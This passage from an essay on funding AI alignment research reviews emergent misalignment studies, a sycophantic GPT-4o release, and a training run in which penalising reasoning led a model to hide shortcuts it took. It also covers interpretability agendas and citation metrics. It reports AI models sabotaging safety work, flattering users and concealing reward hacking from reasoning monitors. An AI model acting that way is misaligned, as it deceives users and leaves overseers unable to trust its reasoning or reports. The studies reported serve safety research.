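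They then looked for a cause inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features. Each feature tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text. The procedure was roughly as follows:

1. Record how active each of about 2.1 million features is before and after the harmful fine-tuning.
2. Take the 1,000 features whose activity rose most.
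3. Turn each one up in the original model to see whether it causes misalignment, and down in the misaligned models to see whether it removes it.
4. Read the texts that activate the features with the strongest effects.

The strongest feature, which Wang and colleagues named the "toxic persona", responds mainly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Turning it up made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

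Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from the text it first trains on, including malicious ones. An assistant who quietly gives a novice unsafe code is more likely to be malicious than helpful, so training on such examples strengthens the malicious characters, along with their other habits. Evans adds that the model could learn to limit its malice to code, but no example rewards it for staying decent elsewhere.

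*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a set of directions in a model's internal activity that existed before the harmful training. Blocking them throughout the training cut misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while adding them to the original model caused misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers. The experiment is strong because it tests both removing and adding the suspected cause, but it used only one model, with 14 billion parameters.

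### The doubts that followed

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that a model trained on harmful data switches to an evil character. They used the original model's internal representations to measure how similar 822 questions were to the harmful training data. After the training, the most similar questions tended to get the most evil answers. The correlation between a question's distance from the training data and the evilness of its answer averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Instructing a model to play an evil character produced no such pattern.

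That correlation probably looks stronger than it would for any single question, because Li and colleagues averaged the answers in groups of up to 20 questions and reported the best-performing layer of each network. They also found that rewriting the same content from advice into code, or the reverse, reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5% across the models and datasets they tried. So the format matters, as Betley and colleagues had already seen with the number sequences.

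These findings rule out the simplest explanation, that the model becomes uniformly evil. They fit better with the mixture Evans describes, in which the helpful character still answers most of the time and a malicious one sometimes takes over. A question that resembles the training data could make the takeover more likely. This is an attempt to reconcile the two sides. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which proposes a more detailed test, describes the cause as still contested.

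The same paper also reports that rates of emergent misalignment shift substantially when researchers score identical answers with a different grader or threshold, so a published figure of 20% or 40% depends partly on how the answers were scored. The contrast with the original model, which gave no misaligned answers on the eight questions, is more convincing than the exact rate.

The evidence for the apparent cures is weaker. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that further training on about 120 examples of secure code reduced misalignment from 17.7% to 0.1%. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found at first that a few good examples repaired a model almost immediately, but most of that effect came from a difference in length between the good and bad answers. When the lengths were matched, the models went back and forth between good and bad behaviour as the training changed. The OpenAI result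 may not have the same flaw, but anyone who wants to rely on it should check.

Evans described another way a fix for misalignment can seem to work when it hasn't. His team trained a model on ordinary recipes mixed with a few for fish dishes that included poison. The model gave sensible answers when asked how to make money quickly, but suggested stealing cargo when asked how to do so in the maritime industry. Mixing in good data had confined the misalignment to one topic, where a standard test would be unlikely to find it.

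Nature published the work in January 2026, about eleven months after the preprint. By then other groups had reproduced the effect and proposed explanations. The first version of the experiment was rather artificial, but Evans reports that Anthropic later made it much more realistic. Its researchers used something close to the company's normal training and let a Claude model learn to cheat on some of its coding exercises. The model then misbehaved more generally, and when the researchers gave it real work on safety research, it tried to sabotage that work.

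### Two smaller surprises

The Truthful AI researchers found a second odd effect while trying to understand some strange results. They had trained a model to respond with 19th-century names that are no longer used when asked to name a bird. The model then answered other questions as if it were living in the 19th century. It might mention the electric telegraph when asked about a recent invention, and it expressed some of the period's views about women.

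About 200 examples were enough to produce the effect. Evans says this was an accident and that the effect appears in only some models. It matters because the training data contained nothing bad, so a company that filtered out every harmful example could still change a model's character unintentionally.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found an unexpected problem in a model they were using for comparison. They wanted to know whether safety training affected emergent misalignment, so they repeated the experiments on a "helpful-only" GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained to answer every request and used for internal tests. This model already scored 7% for misalignment before any harmful fine-tuning. Nobody had known that it was recommending suicide to vulnerable users who hadn't asked about it.

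Anthropic had a similar experience, according to Evans. Its helpful-only models, which staff were using to develop other models, turned out to have some unintended malicious tendencies. Both companies used these models as testing tools, which are easy to forget to test.

### A warning that OpenAI overruled

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company withdrew it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI was candid about what went wrong, though this is a company's account of its own mistake, written a week later.

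The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers as an extra training signal. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Before a release, OpenAI runs automatic tests, tries the model on a small share of users, and has experienced staff spend time talking to it. The new version did well on the automatic tests, and the users seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly worried about its tone and style, and no expert tester specifically reported flattery. OpenAI had no release test for flattery, although some of its researchers were studying related problems.

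The company therefore had to choose between good numbers and a vague complaint. It chose the numbers, a decision it now calls "the wrong call". The rollout finished on a Friday, and by Sunday staff could see something was wrong. They changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

The trial's good results were weaker evidence than they seemed. A sycophantic model will score well in a trial that measures whether people are pleased. User ratings had also been part of the training, so the trial was partly measuring what the company had just trained the model to do. OPERA's second test had the same problem, because it used the same faulty cable as the first.

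It is less clear that OpenAI should have held back the update because of the complaint alone. In its account, OpenAI doesn't say how many earlier releases had also felt slightly off to someone and turned out fine. If testers often feel this way, a company that stopped every time would seldom release anything.

But OpenAI could have investigated the testers' unease before deciding whether to release the model. Betley's team also started with something vague, a score of 40 out of 100, and turned it into questions that could show what was wrong. OpenAI could have asked each uneasy tester for ten conversations where the model felt off, run the same prompts through the old version, and had other staff compare the answers without knowing which version wrote them. That might have taken a day or two, and it would probably have shown the flattery, because ordinary users noticed it over a weekend.

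OpenAI afterwards added tests for flattery to its release process. It also said it would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and user trials look good. That gives testers more influence, but they will still have to describe their concerns well enough for someone to check them.

### A penalty in the wrong place

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes an accident that served as an experiment. One training run included a penalty meant to discourage a model from taking shortcuts, or getting a good score without doing the task as intended. By mistake, the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning.

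The model then discussed shortcuts openly 61% less often, but the share that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone judging the run by the model's reasoning would have seen a large improvement, much of which was not real.

Korbak had warned that training pressure could distort a model's reasoning in this way, and several alignment agendas depend on that not happening. Labs have good reason not to apply such pressure deliberately to an important model, so the accident provided evidence that would otherwise have been hard to get. Google cites the case to explain why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

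A single run with a mistaken setting is limited evidence because it lacks a controlled comparison. The obvious next step is to repeat the accident on purpose with smaller models. A grantee could train two copies of a model with public weights on the same tasks, applying the penalty to the reasoning of only one, then repeat this with penalties of different strengths. The results would show how strong the penalty must be to make reasoning misleading.

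The case also shows the value of a second measurement. Google could discover the hidden shortcuts only because it had some way to detect them other than reading the model's reasoning. A lab that monitors only reasoning could make the same mistake without finding out.

### The cases side by side

| Case | What was odd | Who noticed | What check came next | What it changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | A model trained on insecure code rated its alignment at 40 out of 100 | Betley and Sztyber-Betley | A napalm request, then harmless questions, then controls | Started a new line of research on how narrow training spreads |
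| Old bird names | A model answered as if it lived in the 19th century | The same research group | Trials on other models, with mixed results | Showed that harmless data can also have broad effects |
| Helpful-only GPT-4o | A comparison model recommended suicide unprompted | OpenAI researchers | Further training on ordinary human-written answers, which made it worse | Revealed an unknown fault in a model used for internal tests |
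| GPT-4o update | The model felt slightly off | Some of OpenAI's expert testers | No specific check before release | Led to a withdrawal and new release rules |
| Google's penalty | Shortcuts disappeared from the reasoning more than from the behaviour | Google | A count of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention | Supported Google's policy of not penalising reasoning |

In the two cases where someone first had only a vague sign, the outcome depended mostly on what happened next. Betley's team had time to ask more questions and nothing to release. OpenAI had to decide on a launch, and its user trials already seemed to answer the question. An alignment team with a paper due next week is in much the same position as OpenAI was, which is one reason to protect some time for following up surprises.

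A funder can't estimate from these five cases how often an anomaly in AI research turns out to matter, because people know about them, as with the famous stories from physics, because something came of them. Some companies may also have had accidents like Google's without noticing or disclosing them. OpenAI could start to estimate a rate by comparing its testers' notes on each past release with the problems users later reported.

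## Judging the portfolio and ending agendas

Suppose the foundation with $20 million funded twenty unusual projects two years ago and now has to judge them. Counting citations to the resulting papers would be an easy start, but early counts tend to understate the value of unusual work.

### Early citations and novel papers

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against novelty in science*, studied research articles published in 2001 and followed their citations for 14 years. They counted an article as novel if it cited two journals that no earlier article had cited together. A new pair counted for more if researchers usually cited the two journals alongside different sets of other journals.

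Only 11% of articles made any new combination. Wang and colleagues called an article highly novel if its score was in the top 1% of its field, and moderately novel if it made a new combination but scored lower. The citations of highly novel articles varied 15% more than those of comparable articles without new combinations. Their odds of being among the most cited 1% of their field were 40% higher, which raises the chance only from about 1% to 1.4%.

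In the first three years after publication, highly novel articles were less likely than ordinary ones to be among the most cited. Their advantage appeared in the fourth year and then grew. Moderately novel articles took at least nine years to gain an advantage. Highly novel articles also appeared in journals whose impact factor, a measure of how often researchers cite a journal's recent articles, was 18% lower. A funder who judges papers by early citations or journal names will therefore undervalue those most likely to become highly cited later.

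A team with a two-year grant might publish its main paper after 18 months. At renewal, the funder would have only six months of citations to judge it by, and highly novel papers do worst in that early period.

The delay may be shorter in alignment, where other groups reproduced emergent misalignment within months. Wang and colleagues suggest that the delay occurs because established researchers resist new approaches and others need time to build on them. Fast experiments help researchers build on new approaches sooner but may do little to reduce the resistance.

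Novel papers were also more likely to become highly cited in other fields, but not necessarily in their own. If Bergemann and Morris's work on AI incentives follows this pattern, economists may be slower than alignment researchers to see its value. A funder seeking opinions on it should ask both groups.

### The disruption index

A citation count doesn't distinguish a paper that changed a field's direction from one that added a useful detail. Researchers designed the disruption index, also known as the CD index, to do this. To calculate it, they take the papers published over a set period after the one they are studying, often five years, and count three groups:

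- F is the number that cite the paper but none of its references.
- B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references.
- R is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper.

The index is (F − B) / (F + B + R), so it runs from −1 to 1. If F is 20, B is 10 and R is 70, the index is 10/100, or 0.1. In *Disruption eruption*, Curry and Waltman (2026) think the basic assumption is reasonable. If later researchers cite a paper but not its sources, the paper seems to have broken away from earlier work.

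In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in Nature that the average index had fallen for decades across about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. Many people took this as evidence that science was running out of big ideas.

Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, attributed the decline to papers that databases list with no references. For such a paper, B and R are both zero, so a single citation gives it the maximum score of 1. A bug in plotting software had hidden papers with this score from one of the original charts, although the averages still included them. Papers listed without references became rarer over time, and removing them almost eliminated the decline for papers. Holst and colleagues also checked 100 papers listed without references and found that 93 had them.

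In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) replied by running their critics' statistical model on the original data. The index for papers still fell, by nearly as much as the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one. They also found that about a fifth of the entries they could check in the critics' main dataset were not research. The dataset included 456 "For Dummies" guides and *The Cat in the Hat Comes Back*. Web of Science, the database behind the original result for papers, contained 48 of the 100 papers that Holst and colleagues had looked up, and it listed the references correctly for 45 of those 48.

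Nature published the criticism and the reply in August 2026. By then Holst and colleagues were making a weaker claim, that flaws in the data "can partially drive" the decline, according to the title of their comment as given by their university (VUB, 2026). INSEAD, the business school where Park works, counts more than 100 other studies that found a decline, some without using citations. However, studies that use the same index share its faults. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025) are among the critics who argue that the growing number of citations in the literature distorts the index even when every record is correct.

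The disruption index probably still declines after the corrections, but it is less clear that it measures what people care about. Larrègue and Gingras (2026) argue that it does not, in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*. Zhou, Zhang and Bi (2026), in *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices*, propose testing whether an index can identify papers already known from other evidence to be highly disruptive, and whether it can do so better than a simple citation count. They found substantial limitations in several widely studied versions of the index.

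Errors matter more in a single portfolio than in a study of millions of papers. Suppose a funder's grants produce twenty papers with an average index of 0.02. If a database loses one paper's reference list, that paper's index jumps to 1 and the average rises to 0.07. An alignment funder would also have to wait years to calculate the index. These doubts also weaken the earlier evidence based on such measures, including the reshelving study by Nahm and colleagues and one of Azoulay and Greenblatt's four measures of risk.

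### What a funder can record sooner

A funder with only a few years needs outcomes that show up sooner. The table gives four, with the main weakness of each.

| Outcome | What to ask for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A finding changed what a lab does | The old practice, the new one, and someone at the lab who can confirm the reason | Favours research that is convenient for labs now |
| A test ruled out an assumption | The assumption, who relied on it, and the test | A poor test can discredit a good idea |
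| A team stopped a project early | The date, the reason and the money saved | A team can raise the number by starting weak projects |
| Other researchers followed up | Work by people with no connection to the team | People follow fashions, and cheap experiments attract more follow-up |

One example of the first outcome is *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained one copy of a model to describe the model's internal activity in words, and a second copy to reconstruct the activity from the description. The second copy can succeed only if the description contains enough of the right information. Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model believed it was in a test but didn't say so.

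Even a clear case like this doesn't show that the new practice made anyone safer. A funder could ask the lab what it would have done without the research, although the lab may not know or want to say. Theoretical work such as agent foundations will nearly always score zero on this measure, so the funder shouldn't use it to compare theorists with engineers.

Ruling out an assumption is more valuable when several projects depend on it. If a $300,000 test shows that models' written reasoning no longer reflects what they do, a funder with ten monitoring projects that rely on this reasoning can redirect millions of dollars. Disproving an assumption that nobody held saves no money, so the funder should record who relies on an assumption before anyone tests it.

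Stopping a project early is only useful if the team does something better with the money. A funder who rewards early stops may get too many of them, since ambitious ideas usually look bad for a while. Follow-up work is harder for a team to manufacture, but it can refute the original result. A refutation may mean that other people took the idea seriously, or just that the original experiment was careless, and someone has to read it to tell which.

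Combining the four into one score would be a mistake. Curry (2026), in *Meta Morsels 3*, quotes a warning about Goodhart's Law, the rule of thumb that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Grantees would soon learn which outcome earned the most points. A one-page account of the best evidence for each project is harder to game, though it takes longer to read.

### Why the best results matter more than the failure rate

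Suppose each of the twenty projects had a 10% chance of a major success, independently of the others. On average, two would succeed and 18 would fail. Even if the funder chose every project well, there would be about a 12% chance (0.9^20) that all twenty failed.

Suppose two portfolios of twenty projects cost the same. In the first, every project is safe and produces 1 unit of useful progress, for a total of 20. In the second, each project has a 10% chance of producing 30 units and otherwise produces nothing, so the total is 60 on average. A board that judged portfolios by their failure rates would prefer the first, although the second produces three times as much progress on average.

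The board should add up the value of the few best results and compare the total with the cost of the whole portfolio, including the failures. Leaving out the failures would make any funder with enough projects look good, because at least one project will eventually succeed.

Twenty failures still give the funder some evidence about the projects' odds. If each project had a 2% chance of success, all twenty would fail about 67% of the time, which is 5.5 times as often as if each had a 10% chance. A funder who initially thought 2% and 10% were equally likely should now be about 85% confident that the chance was 2%. That is a good reason to review how the funder chooses projects, but it doesn't prove the funder chose badly.

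A longer record is much more informative. Out of 100 independent projects, a funder making 10% bets would see at least five successes 98% of the time, while a funder making 2% bets would see that many only 5% of the time. An alignment funder may not have five years to build such a record, but several funders could pool theirs. Each would have to write down its estimates before the projects start, because people easily remember a failed project as a long shot.

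Correlated bets make failures harder to interpret. If twenty projects depend on one doubtful assumption and all fail, the failures are mainly evidence about the assumption. How much a failure reveals about an idea also depends on why the project failed. An idea that failed a fair test is less promising than before, but a team that couldn't get enough computing power has learned almost nothing about its idea.

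### How to end an agenda

Most individual projects end when their grants run out. A focused agenda can continue much longer, because the team has built tools, hired specialists and told people that the approach will work. The funder's reputation is at stake too. The funder and the team can agree more easily on what would count as failure before the first payment, when neither has much to lose.

The agreement can fit on one page. The example below is for a made-up agenda on detecting deception from a model's internal activity.

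| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| First payment | $1 million for one year |
| Test | Find planted deception in a model that the team has not seen |
| Condition for stopping | The method finds no more than a simple classifier does |
| Later payment | $2 million over two more years if the method does better |
| Estimate at the start | A 20% chance that the agenda will eventually work |
| Conditions for reopening | Someone finds a better way to divide up a model's activity, or the simple classifier stops working on newer models |

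Suppose 90% of the agendas that would eventually work pass the test, as do 30% of those that wouldn't. Without stages, each agenda costs $3 million and has a 20% chance of working, so the average cost per success is $15 million. With stages, 42% of agendas pass and receive the second payment. The average cost per agenda falls to $1.84 million and the chance of success falls to 18%, so each success costs about $10 million. The funder saves about a third of the cost per success but loses one in ten of the agendas that would have worked.

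Funding research in stages can also make researchers more cautious. In Manso's model, people avoid new methods if one bad year ends their funding. The funder can reduce this problem by continuing to support the team if its agenda fails the test, for instance by paying salaries for six more months or letting the team propose a different agenda. The Howard Hughes institute similarly kept giving some money to investigators who lost their appointments. The date of the test, like a renewal date, should depend on how long a serious attempt takes.

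ARPA-E, the American energy agency, gives its programme directors wide discretion to choose projects and manages those projects closely afterwards. Teams agree technical milestones with the agency and report on them regularly. A director can change the milestones or the schedule, or end the project. A project that misses a milestone can therefore continue with new targets. For example, a director might decide that a battery is too expensive for cars but worth developing for power grids.

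ARPA-E's practice is good evidence that a public funder can change projects and end them early, but much weaker evidence that directors end the right ones, because nobody sees what those projects would have produced. Alignment funders would also find the method harder to use, because their projects seldom have such clear targets. A sympathetic director can keep an agenda going indefinitely by lowering its targets, so the funder should save every old version of them.

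Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* is a useful model for such a record. It is a public archive of safety goals that the company has completed or substantially changed. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around some of its own safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. The entry gives a deadline, the comparison that would determine whether the goal was met, and the company's "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. A later note gives the date when Anthropic judged that it had met the goal. This was the company's own assessment, and a funder would learn more from an equally detailed record of a failure.

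The record of a stopped agenda should include the results, code, data, and a reason for stopping that is detailed enough for an outsider to dispute. For example, "The method found 40% of planted cases and the simple classifier found 55%" is better than "The approach didn't scale" because a later researcher can check it.

Reopening a stopped agenda should be cheap but not automatic. In the staged example, the funder stops 58 of every 100 agendas, and only two of those would have worked. Repeating the same test on all 58 would be poor value even if the test were free, because about 19 would pass, nearly all by mistake, and each success would cost about $21 million. It makes more sense to reopen an agenda when a condition listed on the original page is met. A $50,000 grant and one month of access to the old code might be enough to find out whether the reason for stopping still holds.

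### Interpretability's changes of direction

Researchers have abandoned or revived several agendas in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Early researchers tried to work out what each neuron, one of the many simple units in a neural network, responded to. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives three reasons why the field turned away from this approach. A single neuron often responded to several unrelated things, models seemed to represent the same concept differently in different layers, and a single fact seemed to be stored across many neurons.

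The leading explanation for the mixed neurons was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. Researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity into many separate features. At one point, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to do more basic research on them.

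In 2025 the team largely abandoned that bet. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had tested whether sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful intent in prompts unlike those in the training data. Linear probes, simple classifiers trained directly on a model's activity, did better and took little compute. Because of this and other work, the team lowered the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders "for the moment".

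In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) also saw promise in sparse autoencoders for tasks such as spotting poor-quality data, until they found that simpler methods could achieve similar results. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) later tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data with known true features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features.

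This was good evidence for Google DeepMind's decision, since the team had used a practical task and a strong alternative. But a linear probe needs labelled examples, so it can only detect something a researcher has already thought of. By moving away from sparse autoencoders, the team gave up some chance of finding things it hadn't thought to look for. That same year, OpenAI researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find the "toxic persona" behind emergent misalignment. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) included new work on sparse autoencoders as late as June.

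In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described how Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to solving specific safety problems directly and measuring progress by experiment. The change gives the team faster feedback but makes it less likely to produce a complete account of how a model works, which might be needed if a future system can defeat narrower tests.

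Researchers became interested in neurons again in late 2026, partly because of Nick Cammarata, who had earlier helped turn people away from them. Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, had worked with Chris Olah on an image model in which information about cars seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Many researchers took this as evidence of superposition. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata now argues that they misread it, because no later part of the network uses the supposedly hidden information. He says it was the only such example he ever saw.

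Cammarata also thinks that flaws in the image model's design, along with weak tools, made its last layer unreadable. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, at least 99% of that layer's neurons became easy to interpret. From a preliminary audit of a language model, he estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activity, counted separately) have one main job. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentage depends on what counts as one job.

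If he is right, much of the field gave up a useful approach on very little evidence. A written record might have exposed the problem earlier. Anyone who saw that an important argument for superposition depended on one example could have spent a few weeks looking for a second.

Shone and Dunlap, of Anthropic, reached a similar view by looking at what neurons contribute to a model's output. In their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. One neuron adds the word "John" both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about who wrote one of the Gospels. The neuron's role seems senseless if one looks only at the topics that activate it, but its effect on the output is fairly simple.

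A model can be hard to understand even if each of its neurons is easy to understand. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that switching off the weakest 92% of the neuron activity they tested in one model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit on added error to 23 open models and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many per token (a word or part of one) as the smallest. Explaining a single answer could therefore become harder as models grow.

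*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons detect harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Sparse autoencoders also did worse than trained classifiers in 2025, so a funder who stopped work on any method that failed to beat one would probably stop work on neurons too. That might be a mistake, because neurons need no labels and also helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in fine-tuned models. A fairer condition would test the method on behaviour that nobody has described to the auditor in advance.

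In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on December 3, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to concentrate on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. The team now puts more effort into research that could affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with some new basic research on how models think and generalise.

The reasons are mostly Anthropic's current needs. Its models have behaved badly in real incidents, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" at the time. The company also found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading what it does write may catch less. The team is therefore working on monitors that inspect a model's internal activity, though Lindsey says such tools are not yet reliable enough to be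 the main defence.

These are strong reasons for a company that has to release and monitor models, but weaker ones for everyone else to do the same. Google DeepMind's team had already moved away from full reverse engineering, and Anthropic's announcement came only weeks after Cammarata argued that the outlook for understanding networks was far better than he had feared. Lindsey's team could still be right, since a complete explanation might take much longer than 18 months even if most neurons are readable. But with both teams concentrating on nearer-term goals, less of the long-term work will happen unless someone else funds it.

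An outside funder could reopen the question with a six-month trial. An independent team would try to explain one unwanted behaviour in a model with public weights by studying only its neurons, and then predict what the model would do if they switched off some of those neurons. A second team would try to make the same predictions from the model's outputs alone. If the first team did no better, the funder could stop there and publish both sets of predictions.
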